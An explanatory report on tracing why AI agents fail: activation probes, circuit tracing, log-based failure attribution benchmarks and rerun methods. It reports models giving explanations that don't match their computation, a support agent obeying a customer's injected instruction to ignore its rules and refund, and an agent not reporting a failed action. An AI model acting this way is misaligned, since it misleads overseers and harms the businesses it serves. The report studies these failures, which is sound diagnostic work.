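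An agent's notes also make its ideas more resilient. Suppose the airline agent's reasoning at step 9 includes the sentence "The ticket is refundable, so I can cancel it." If a researcher removes the sentence, the agent can read the same claim in its note from step 3 and write it again. The sentence would seem resilient, but its content would come from the note. Resampling the reasoning at step 3, before the note exists, could show whether a particular sentence led the agent to misstate the rule.

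Models may also come to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In September 2026, before OpenAI released its Astra model, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed a press report that the model would use "recurrent depth". In general, a network with recurrent depth passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces the next piece of text, and this extra computation produces no text that could be resampled.

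### Finding a plan in an agent's activations

The clearest example of an unwritten plan comes from a small agent that plays Sokoban, which Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent's network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Nobody gave the agent a model of the game or a planning algorithm.

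Bush and colleagues looked for plans with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input and predicts whether they represent some concept. If $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of weights for class $k$, the score for that class is

$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g,$$

and the probe chooses the class with the highest score. Because a probe is so simple, it can succeed only if the information is already present in the activations in an easily readable form.

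For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The labels came from the agent's later moves. Each layer holds 32 numbers per square, so a probe with five classes needs only 160 weights. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

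Probes trained on the network's activations predicted the agent's future moves far better than similar probes trained on the board itself, which served as a control. If the two had done equally well, the activation probes might have been computing the moves from the position instead of detecting a plan in the network.

The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. The network seemed to extend these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In one example, it started with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate with each round of computation, as expected if the agent was improving its plan.

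### Changing the plan

A probe can also detect information that a network holds but never uses. To test whether the agent used its plans, Bush and colleagues changed them. They added a probe's weights for class $k$ to the activations for a square:

$$g' = g + w_k.$$

The score for class $k$ becomes $w_k^{\top}(g + w_k) = l_k + \lVert w_k \rVert^2$, so the activations now represent that class more strongly.

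They designed levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. During play, they added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. In one set of levels, the routes were for the agent itself, and in the other, they were for a box. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers made changes of similar size in random directions:

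| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effects of the random changes to the agent's route varied greatly, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points over five attempts, so some random changes diverted the agent fairly often. The evidence is weakest for the box's route in the first layer and strongest in the third. Overall, the results strongly suggest that the agent acts on the plans the probes detect.

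The probes show what the network represents about its future moves, which a simulator's forecasts do not. If the agent plans a route that turns out to be blocked, the probes can reveal the mistaken plan before the agent acts on it.

But Bush and colleagues had to guess in advance which concepts the agent would use, and those concepts were easier to find because the network's layers had the same grid layout as the board. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later study of a Sokoban agent of the same type, read plans directly from individual channels of the network, without probes. Neither approach shows researchers where to look in an agent that edits software, whose possible plans don't correspond to squares on a board.

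### Planning inside a language model

Language models can plan ahead too. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, the network already represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit". The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. As with the Sokoban agent, changing the plan changed what followed. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a representation of "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

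Such methods can also check written reasoning against the computation behind it. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the network represented the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, its written reasoning sometimes included a calculation that the researchers found no trace of in the network. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. Someone who read only the written steps might have found the cosine calculation as convincing as the square root.

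A model's explanation can seem sincere and still describe a method the model didn't use. Claude added 36 and 59 by using one path to estimate the total and another to find the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools. Anthropic suggests that models learn to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but have to develop their own ways of calculating.

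For the cancelled ticket, attribution could only locate the slip, but similar methods could help explain it. The activations at step 3 might show that the network represented the fare as refundable before it wrote the note, which would mean it had misread the rule. Or they might show that it represented the rule correctly and still wrote the wrong word. An engineer would treat these as different faults. To confirm either explanation, a researcher would have to change the representation and see whether the note changed with it.

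Doing this for a whole run is far beyond what the Anthropic study attempted. Even on short prompts, its method captured only a fraction of the network's computation, and some of what it showed may have been an artifact of the method. People needed several hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a single tool result can be far longer than such a prompt.

### Plans kept in notes and files

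The difficulty comes partly from length and partly from how the agent carries information between steps. The Sokoban agent sees the whole board and keeps its plan in the network's memory from one move to the next, while a typical language model agent relies mainly on text. It may write a to-do list in a file at step 12, lose the original discussion when the software shortens its context, and read the file again at step 90. A probe at step 90 might detect the plan without showing that it came from the file.

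The plan can also change while the network isn't running. A colleague may edit the to-do list, or a failing test may add an error message that changes the agent's course. To explain the change, someone would need both the activations and a record of who or what altered each file and when.

An advantage of plans in files is that people can read and change them without access to the neural network. But a to-do list may be no more faithful than other written reasoning, since an agent can write a list and then ignore it. A simple test is to swap two independent items on the list and let the agent choose its next action several times. If it still starts with the same task, the order on the list probably wasn't guiding it.

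## Can a reader of the log find the step where a run went wrong?

Companies that can't inspect a model's activations have to work out from the log why a run failed. Failure attribution means reading the log of a failed run and naming the step that caused the failure and, in a team of agents, the agent responsible. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), experts took about half an hour to annotate each failed run, and the runs averaged 33 steps. Because the work is so slow for people, researchers usually give it to a language model.

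### What makes a step decisive

Most of this research uses the definition from Who&When, a benchmark released in 2025. The decisive error step is the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. For a mistaken step $t$, let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly there. In a failed run, the decisive step is

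$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 1\,\}.$$

In the cancelled-ticket example, correcting either step 3 or step 9 would have made the run succeed, so the decisive step is step 3, the earlier of the two.

The definition assumes that correcting one step is enough to rescue the run. If either of two mistakes would ruin the run on its own, as with the wrong account number and the wrong amount, no step qualifies. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) drops the requirement that a single correction would rescue the run, partly because several errors often compound. It also gives the practical reason that people who label logs have neither a perfect replacement for the mistaken step nor a way to regenerate the rest of the run, so they have to imagine both. The definition also doesn't settle whether a correction counts if it rescues only six attempts in ten.

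Some failures contain no step that ruined the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied failed runs on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. They replayed each run's actions and counted a step as decisive only if it changed the database in a way that put the correct result out of reach. Only 66 of 596 failures had such a step, about 2% of the retail failures and nearly 40% of the airline failures. In the rest, the agent gave up while the task was still possible, often by handing the customer to a human. For these failures, the label by convention marks the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end of the run.

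A rule that always names the last step was therefore right 67–96% of the time on these runs without reading the log. On failures with a confirmed decisive step, the rule did little better than chance. An accuracy figure for failure attribution means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of a rule like this. Which step counts as decisive also depends on the definition. Under Naagarajan and Streif's criterion, it is step 9 in the cancelled-ticket example, because the customer had a seat until then.

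### Experts who disagree

In and colleagues asked three experts to mark every step they thought had contributed to the failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement was about strategy. If the agents start by writing code, an expert who thinks they should have searched the web first will mark a mistake, while an expert who accepts either order will not.

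These figures probably overstate the disagreement about the decisive step, because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators instead chose one step and one responsible component per run. Before any discussion, their agreement was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the component, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 runs from Who&When and found the label for where the run went wrong uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In one run, they first looked for a web page by scrolling and then tried a calendar. During the second attempt, the coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem.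 A reader could reasonably blame either agent. In seven of the 14 uncertain runs, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step.

Uncertainty in the labels affects the scores. GPT-5 named the labelled step in 53% of the runs with a clear label but in only 7% of the others. Even a model that read a log perfectly would lose points whenever it and the annotators chose different but reasonable steps.

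### What models find when asked directly

Who&When contains 184 failed runs by teams of language model agents, whose members coordinate the work, browse the web or write code. Of these, 126 have at most ten steps. The other 58 average 52 steps, and the longest has 130. Each run has labels for the responsible agent and the decisive step.

The benchmark's creators asked models to find the step in three ways:

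- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names a step.
- Step by step: the model reads one more step at a time and decides whether it is the decisive mistake.
- Binary search: the model chooses the half of the log that contains the mistake, then halves that part again until one step remains.

In 2025, the best method for finding the step where a run went wrong was right in 14.2% of runs, and the best method for finding the agent responsible was right in 53.5%. A random guess at the step would be right in about 12% of the short runs and 5% of the long ones.

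Part of the problem was how the researchers presented the logs. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps and added a short version of the annotators' instructions, GPT-4o's accuracy on the long runs rose from 6% to 24%. Training also helped. *AgenTracer* trained a model with 8 billion parameters on failures made by replaying runs and planting faults in them. That model outperformed much larger models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18.18%.

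By October 2026, commercial models had become much better at this without special training. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report these results on Who&When:

| Model | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs | Right agent, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% | 68% |
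| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% | 82% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so one run changes a percentage by 1.6 points in the first column and 3.6 in the others. The best and worst models on long runs differ by only four runs, which is too few to rank the models. But all five models do worse on long runs than on short ones.

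Finding the agent at fault is easier than finding the step, because one agent may produce many of the steps. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 of the 28 long runs but the right step in only 10. When a run has only one tool-using agent, naming the agent doesn't help locate the error.

In and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks underrated models by accepting only one answer. They had each model read each log three times, ranked the steps by how often the model named them, and compared this ranking with one based on how many experts had marked each step. A score of 1 means a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for a random ranking. This supports their argument to some extent, but the test is easier than naming one decisive step because a model gets credit for finding any step that an expert marked. Accepting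 only one answer also can't be the whole problem, since the models' rankings, too, matched the experts' much less well on long runs.

### Signals that the answers leave out

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether models represent more about a failure than appears in their answers. They used seven small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the same kind of linear probe that detected the Sokoban agent's plans. The probe reads the model's activations at the end of each step and scores how likely that step is to be the labelled mistake. The step with the highest score is its prediction.

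On short runs, the probes were right 37–48% of the time, while the best of three ways of prompting the same models was right 11–24% of the time. On long runs, the probes were right 18–29% of the time and the best prompting method 4–18%. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled runs, while the models answered without examples. A probe could pick up the annotators' habits, such as how early in a run they tend to place the mistake. Zheng and colleagues also trained probes at two points in every layer and don't explain how they chose which result to report. If they chose by test accuracy, the figures are too high.

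A separate experiment makes that less of a worry. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a similar probe on the activations of Qwen3.5-9B and chose the layer without using the test runs. The probe identified the right step in 44% of short runs and 21% of long ones, compared with 17% and 11% when they showed the same model the whole log and asked it for the step. The activations therefore contain useful information that the model's answers omit, but this may reflect which steps annotators tend to choose as much as what caused the failure.

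Zheng and colleagues then tried to get this information into the answers, using a method they call grafting. They first used labelled runs to find attention heads that tend to focus on the mistaken step, and other heads that determine which step number the model writes. When the model reads a new run, the method uses the first group to pick a step and pushes the second group towards that step's number. Accuracy rose to 22–38% on short runs and 11–29% on long ones, which was better than the best prompt for every model.

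### When symptoms look worse than the mistake

After a mistake, an agent may call tools that fail, contradict itself or keep trying the same thing. These later steps often look much worse than the original mistake, which may have seemed sensible. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination. A method that judges each step on its own will tend to pick one of the later steps instead of the original mistake.

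Their remedy, SOAP, starts by scoring each step separately:

1. A language model reads the log up to step $t$. The average of its activations over the words of that step gives a vector $v_t$.
2. The method collects such vectors from other failed runs, without labels for the mistaken steps, and finds the directions along which the vectors are largest. It keeps a band of these directions.
3. It computes $q(v_t)$, the average squared length of $v_t$ along the directions in the band. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so the band mainly reflects ordinary behaviour, and mistaken steps tend to have a smaller $q$.
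4. The step's score is $S_t = 1/(q(v_t) + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

The next stage passes the scores back to earlier steps. Let $w_{i,t}$ be the share of step $t$'s attention to earlier steps that falls on step $i$. The score that step $i$ receives from later steps is

$$B_i = \frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}\,S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}},$$

and its final score is $S_i + \gamma B_i$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. The method names the step with the highest final score.

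In an invented example, an agent uses a wrong search term (score 3), writes a routine note (score 1) and gets an error message (score 4). On these scores alone, the error message would be the answer. Suppose the error message gives 90% of its attention to the search and 10% to the note, and the note gives all of its attention to the search. Then

$$B_{\text{search}} = \frac{1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 4}{1 + 0.9} \approx 2.4.$$

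With $\gamma = 0.6$, the search's final score is about 4.5. The error message's score stays at 4 because no step follows it, so the method selects the search as the step where the run went wrong.

The formula can also give a large bonus to a step that later steps hardly depend on. In the example, only the error message draws on the note, and only slightly, but $B_{\text{note}} = (0.1 \times 4)/0.1 = 4$, which is larger than the search's bonus. SOAP can avoid this by letting each step pass its score back only to the earlier steps it attends to most. On short runs, accuracy was 47.6% when each step could pass its score to only one earlier step, and 40.2% when it could pass it to all of them.

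### How much the correction helps

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues illustrate SOAP with a real run in which the agents had to find the cheapest way to mail a DVD from Connecticut to Colombia. At step 8, the browsing agent ignored an instruction to look up DHL's prices, opened a FedEx form instead and returned it empty. The coordinator noted that it had the information from FedEx, and the agents continued for another 65 steps without finding a single price. Before the correction, the last step scored highest, at 2.65, just ahead of step 8 at 2.59. The correction raised step 8 to 2.74 and left the last step at 2.65.

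The researchers explain that later steps attended to step 8. But many other steps received similar bonuses, roughly 0.1 to 0.2, and at least one received a larger one. Step 8 moved into first place mainly because the last step can never receive a bonus.

The correction did more than favour early steps, at least on short runs. With Qwen3.5-9B, it raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6%, while penalizing late steps raised it only to 40.7%. On long runs, where symptoms have the most time to accumulate, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 34.5%, or one more correct answer in 87 tests. With a different 8-billion-parameter model, the correction made no difference on long runs.

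SOAP's accuracy of 34.5% on long runs is still impressive for such a small model. It falls within the range that Zheng and colleagues report for commercial models, although the test runs differed. SOAP's accuracy comes almost entirely from the separate scores. SOAP can also give an engineer a shortlist of five steps, which included the labelled one 51% of the time on long runs.

### Tracing what each step used

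A more direct way to separate a mistake from its symptoms is to record where each step got its information. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, have a language model do this in stages:

1. The model works out how messages in the log pair up, such as a tool request and its result, and a small program links the pairs.
2. The method divides a long log into segments. For each one, the model reads that segment in full and summaries of the others.
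3. The model adds a link wherever a step uses earlier content, for instance when a calculation takes a number from a web page. Together, the links form a graph of what each step used.
4. The model lists steps that may have broken the requirements of the task.
5. It traces each suspect back to its sources and forward to its effects, which gives a second graph of how the failure spread.
6. A final judge compares the suspects. For each one, it considers whether a correct action was possible at that point and whether it would have saved the run.

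One run from Who&When shows why the links help. The agents had to count the films shared by two top-ten lists. At step 12, the browsing agent retrieved the domestic ranking, with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, another agent compared the lists but put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the domestic top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*. It counted five shared films instead of six. At step 19, the agents gave five as the answer.

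The graph links step 12 to step 16 and step 16 to step 19. Step 19 only repeats a number, so the judge follows the link back to step 16. The table from step 12 contains the right entry, so the information was still correct when it reached step 16. DeFA therefore identifies step 16, which matches the label. If the table had left out *Demon Slayer*, step 19 would have looked the same, but the mistake would have been at step 12.

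Deng and colleagues tested DeFA with three language models (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max) on Who&When and on 300 text runs from a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*. The table gives the range over the three models:

| Benchmark | Method | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Whole log at once | 15–18% | 46–47% | 61–73% |
| Who&When | DeFA | 49–53% | 55–57% | 69–72% |
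| Who&When Pro | Whole log at once | 68–72% | 79–83% | 89–92% |
| Who&When Pro | DeFA | 76–80% | 80–89% | 93–95% |

On Who&When, DeFA found the exact step about three times as often as the same models did when they read the whole log at once. But in about 30% of runs, reading the whole log gave an answer that was off by exactly one step. Some of these misses may be counting errors, since numbering the steps helped GPT-4o so much. With two of the three models, reading the whole log came within three steps of the right one about as often as DeFA did. An engineer who checks a few steps on either side of the named one would therefore gain less from DeFA than the exact-step results suggest.

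The links help to find the exact step. When Deng and colleagues removed the links of the second graph but gave the final judge the same steps to choose from, accuracy with GLM-5.2 fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. It's less clear how much DeFA would add to a stronger model. The five commercial models in Zheng and colleagues' study identified the right step in 38–47% of the 91 test runs, short and long combined, without such help. DeFA also makes nearly nine model calls per run.

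DeFA's judge also only predicts what a correction would have done. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can tell from a finished log whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it, and that someone has to change the history and let the agent continue. DeFA's graph can show that step 16 passed a wrong count to step 19, but not that the agents would have succeeded with the right one.

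### Why planted errors are easier to find

Who&When Pro gets its labels by taking a successful run, replaying it exactly up to some step and planting an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps the run only if it then fails. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, some of which involve images or video.

DeFA's accuracy rose from 49–53% on Who&When to 76–80% on Who&When Pro. The accuracy of reading the whole log at once rose even more, from 15–18% to 68–72%, so the difference must come mainly from the benchmarks. The labels are one likely reason. The errors in Who&When Pro were planted in runs that had succeeded with the original action, so they meet the definition of a decisive step. In Who&When, people inferred the labels, and some runs may have no single right answer. Who&When Pro also accepts more than one answer for some runs.

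Run length probably matters too. Deng and colleagues count 6–8 steps as intermediate on Who&When Pro and 11–32 as intermediate on Who&When. With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the exact step in 45.8% of Who&When runs of 11–32 steps, but in only 17.2% of runs of 33–130 steps. The 17.2% is consistent with 5 of 29 runs, so it is imprecise, but it is the most relevant figure for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

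Planted errors may also be easier to notice. They occur in runs that were otherwise going well, whereas an agent that fails on its own has often met a task it can't handle and made several mistakes. DeFA named the right kind of error in only 34–41% of the Who&When Pro runs, about half as often as it found the right step. This gap may arise because the error categories overlap, or because the models can detect that a step is odd without being able to identify what is wrong with it. A useful test would plant two errors in one run, one that affects the outcome and one that doesn't. A method that picked the harmless error as often as the harmful one would be detecting odd steps rather than causes of failure.

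### Whether a diagnosis improves later runs

Deng and colleagues also tested whether DeFA's diagnoses help agents do better. They used Trace2Skill, which analyses an agent's past runs and turns the lessons into written instructions for later ones. They replaced its analysis of failed runs with DeFA's, let Trace2Skill learn from 100 spreadsheet tasks and tested the agent on 100 others. They did this with two models, each starting from instructions written by either a person or a model.

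Accuracy was higher with DeFA in all four cases, by 6 to 15 percentage points (9 on average). The largest gain was from 63% to 78%. With 100 test tasks, chance could explain a gain of 6 points, but a real improvement is likely because accuracy rose in all four cases.

The experiment doesn't show that finding the right step helped, because DeFA also supplies an explanation and a type of error, and the experiment didn't compare its diagnoses with equally detailed diagnoses of the wrong step. A general lesson may not need an exact location. In the cancelled-ticket example, "check the fare rule before promising a refund" would prevent the same failure next time, whether the diagnosis named the wrong note at step 3 or the promise that followed it.

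## Does rerunning the agent from a chosen step find the cause?

A developer can test whether a suspected step in the log caused the failure by returning the agent to that step and either letting it choose its action again or giving it a better one.

### Letting the agent choose again

Causal Agent Replay, which Shah presented in June 2026, lets the agent choose again. For each step of a recorded run, the software does the following:

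1. It restores everything the agent had before the step, including its instructions, its list of tools and all earlier messages.
2. It asks the same model for an action again. This is a redraw rather than a correction, because nothing else changes.
3. It lets the agent continue to the end, then repeats the process many times from the same point.
4. It compares the share of reruns that fail with the original result and calculates a confidence interval for the difference.

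The software can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit earlier messages or switch to a different model.

In Shah's main example, a customer tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund does the damage, but the agent has decided by then, so a useful method should point to the decision.

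The cancelled ticket shows why this is difficult. As before, the agent writes the wrong note in 10% of runs, and 90% of runs with the right note succeed. Redrawing single steps of the failed run would then give these results:

| Step redrawn | Reruns that succeed |
|---|---|
| 1: greeting the customer | 81% |
| 2: reading the fare rule | 81% |
| 3: writing the note | 81% |
| 4: looking up the booking | 0% |
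| 9: cancelling the ticket | 0% |

The greeting had no influence on the result, but redrawing it rescues as many runs as redrawing the note, because a rerun from step 1 also redraws step 3. Shah therefore ignores the size of the effect and picks the last step whose confidence interval excludes zero, called the "point of commitment", which is step 3 in this example.

Shah tested the rule on a small simulated model with three steps, where the middle step decided the result, and the rule correctly identified that step. The only other test with a known answer was the simulation of two joint mistakes used to check the Shapley shares. The demonstrations with language model agents used mock tools.

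### Why the last step can be the wrong answer

The step that the rule names can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose that at step 6 the agent has a 5% chance of rereading the fare rule and correcting itself, but didn't do so in the failed run. Redrawing step 6 then makes 5% of reruns succeed. With 20 reruns, a standard bootstrap interval excludes zero only if at least four succeed, which happens about 2% of the time, so the rule will usually name step 3. With 200 reruns, four successes are still enough and happen about 99% of the time, so the rule will almost always name step 6, even though the agent did there what it does in 95% of runs.

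The rule also selects a single step when two are jointly responsible. In the earlier payment example, failure required both a wrong draft and a careless review. Redrawing the draft rescues 91% of reruns and redrawing the review rescues 70%, so the rule selects the later step, the review. If the agent's reviews were careless 90% of the time, redrawing the review would rescue only 10% of reruns, and with 20 reruns the rule would usually select the draft.

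A better measure is how much each step reduced the chance of success. Redrawing a step gives the chance of success just before it, and redrawing the next step gives the chance just after it. The difference is the step's loss, which is 0 for the greeting and 0.81 for the note. When the tools are deterministic, this loss is the negative of the action's advantage.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured these losses in 47 failed attempts to fix real software bugs. The agent used the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. Four stronger models read the logs and marked the first mistake, which gave 162 labels. Only seven of these labels fell where the chance of success dropped most. Shen and colleagues also tested 95 labelled steps directly, and at 64 of them the chance of success did not drop.

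Some of those 64 steps may still have done harm, because with 16 reruns on each side, a loss of 10 or even 20 percentage points could easily go unnoticed. But the measured losses were more useful in practice than a model's labels. Abandoning a run and starting afresh at the point chosen from the measurements raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while doing so at the step a model had labeled lowered it by 3 to 8 points.

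Like sentence resampling, redrawing can't expose a mistake that the agent nearly always makes. Of the 150 tasks in the study, the agent failed 28 in all eight attempts, and Shen and colleagues used only the 21 that it solved in two to six of the eight. Studying a habitual mistake requires someone to supply a better action.

### Giving the agent a better action

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, had a language model write three small corrections for each step of a failed run. They count a step as responsible if at least one of its corrections turns the failure into a success. By this measure, they repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%:

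| Benchmark | Failed runs | Repaired | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 330 | 173 | A language model's prediction |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 488 | 201 | Tests run on the new program |
| SealQA Hard (web search) | 146 | 32 | A language model's prediction |
| MedBrowseComp (medical web search) | 335 | 149 | A language model's prediction |

Only the programming benchmark involved real execution. (According to one passage in the paper's appendix, GSM8K did too, but this contradicts the main text and the description of that experiment.) The other 354 repairs, 64% of the total, depend on a model's prediction of what would have happened. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs from each web benchmark by hand and, leaving out nine unclear cases, confirmed 20 of 22 on SealQA Hard and 25 of 29 on MedBrowseComp. But someone reading an altered log can't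 know which pages a different search would have found. The programming runs avoid this problem, but they are short, since the agent just writes one program and tests it.

*AgenTracer* used real reruns to produce training data. Starting at the first step, the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote a corrected action and the agents continued from there. If they failed again, the software moved on to the next step. It stopped at the first correction that led to success and labelled that step the decisive error. The finished AgenTracer model can be applied to a new log without reruns.

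This search follows the definition of a decisive error step, but it can stop too early if a rerun succeeds by chance. Suppose the real mistake is at step 10 and a rerun from any earlier step has a 10% chance of succeeding regardless of the correction. The probability that the search stops before step 10 is then $1 - 0.9^9$, or 61%.

### Does a successful correction identify the cause?

The person who writes a correction usually knows that the run failed and may know the right answer. In the cancelled ticket example, that person could have the agent reread the fare rule at step 8. The customer would then keep the seat, even though the agent made no mistake at that step.

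AgenTracer gave its correcting model the correct solution, and CausalFlow gave its model the correct answer but told it not to use the answer directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the share of successful corrections fell from 63% to 41% on SealQA Hard and from 65% to 59% on MedBrowseComp, so some corrections on these search tasks had probably succeeded by leading the agent towards the answer. The share hardly changed on GSM8K and rose on MBPP.

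CausalFlow also lacks a control for luck. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, added one by rerunning the agent from the same step with its original action. The score for replacing action $a_t$ with $a'$ is

$$\text{success rate with } a' - \text{success rate with } a_t,$$

with five reruns for each. They used a simulated shop's back office, where agents issue refunds and handle recalls, and 62 failures that agents tended to repeat.

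When Canale and Soulis reran the original action from randomly chosen steps, the agents still succeeded 27.7% of the time. If every rerun had that chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 62% of the time without any correction, and CausalFlow's rule would count that as a repair. ReplayRCA's control cancels this effect. Randomly chosen steps with no correction scored −0.6 points, while Grok 4.7, the best of the 13 models that proposed corrections, scored 51.3.

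Even if reruns succeed more often with a changed step than with the original, that doesn't identify a unique cause. In one run of 44 steps, an agent sent a customer an email that was missing required information. When nine models each rewrote the email at step 43, at least four of five reruns succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email. Two other models instead had the agent look up an order at step 34, and three of five reruns succeeded, compared with none with the original step. Canale and Soulis accept that a repair can work without being at the root cause.

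Their control rules out luck, but not the effect of the information in the correction. To limit that information, they delete explanations and shorten other text, so a model can't send the agent a plan. The agent still learns something from a correction such as a refund with the right amount. A further control would give the agent the same information at a step where it had made no mistake. If just as many runs then succeeded, the information rather than the choice of step would explain the success.

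Some failures also need more than one correction. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a model try to correct 298 failed software runs using the failing tests but not the reference solution. A repair counted only if it succeeded twice. Correcting one step rescued 50.3% of the runs, and allowing up to five edits raised this to 67.1%. When they planted two faults in successful runs, 81% failed, more than with either fault alone.

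A rerun can succeed without fixing the original problem. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. They failed to find the weather records in both the original run and a fresh attempt, but the second time they answered 30% from general knowledge, which the benchmark accepted as correct.

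### When the past can't be restored

Luan and colleagues also measured how reliably a failure recurs. They recorded every reply from the model and the tools in 536 failed web tasks. To return to a chosen step, their software restarts the agents and feeds them the recorded replies, stopping if a request differs from the original. From the chosen step onward, the model and the websites respond live.

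The restored steps matched the record exactly, and the model ran at temperature 0, its least random setting. Yet the same failure returned in only 80.8% of replays, compared with 68.0% when the agents started the whole task again. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the replayed one with a "too many requests" error. The researchers also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once.

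Shah explains that a hosted model's output can vary even at temperature 0, because small rounding differences depend on which other requests the provider processes at the same time. Causal Agent Replay therefore reports how often the model repeats its original action. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed repeated itself exactly. But most companies rent their models, and a provider may update or withdraw one, in which case reruns would test a different agent from the one that failed.

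Shen and colleagues reconstructed only 70 of 94 runs exactly, even though their software tasks ran in isolated containers with no network access. They excluded the other 24, which printed values that change each time.

Rerunning is harder still when tools have irreversible effects. If the airline's cancellation tool is live, a rerun from step 5 may find the ticket already cancelled, or cancel it again after someone has restored it. Recorded replies restore what the agent saw but not the airline's database. A developer would need a copy of the database and a simulated customer, and the result would then depend partly on how realistically that customer responds. Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. Canale and Soulis avoided the problem by building an environment in which software can restore any earlier state and check that every tool result is identical.

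### The cost, and ways to reduce it

With 20 reruns from each step and about 100 steps per rerun, a full scan of a 200-step run would take 400,000 agent steps. At one cent per step, explaining one failure would cost $4,000. The estimated success rates would also be imprecise. If half the reruns from a step succeed, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points in either direction, and the margin for the difference between two neighbouring steps is about 31 points.

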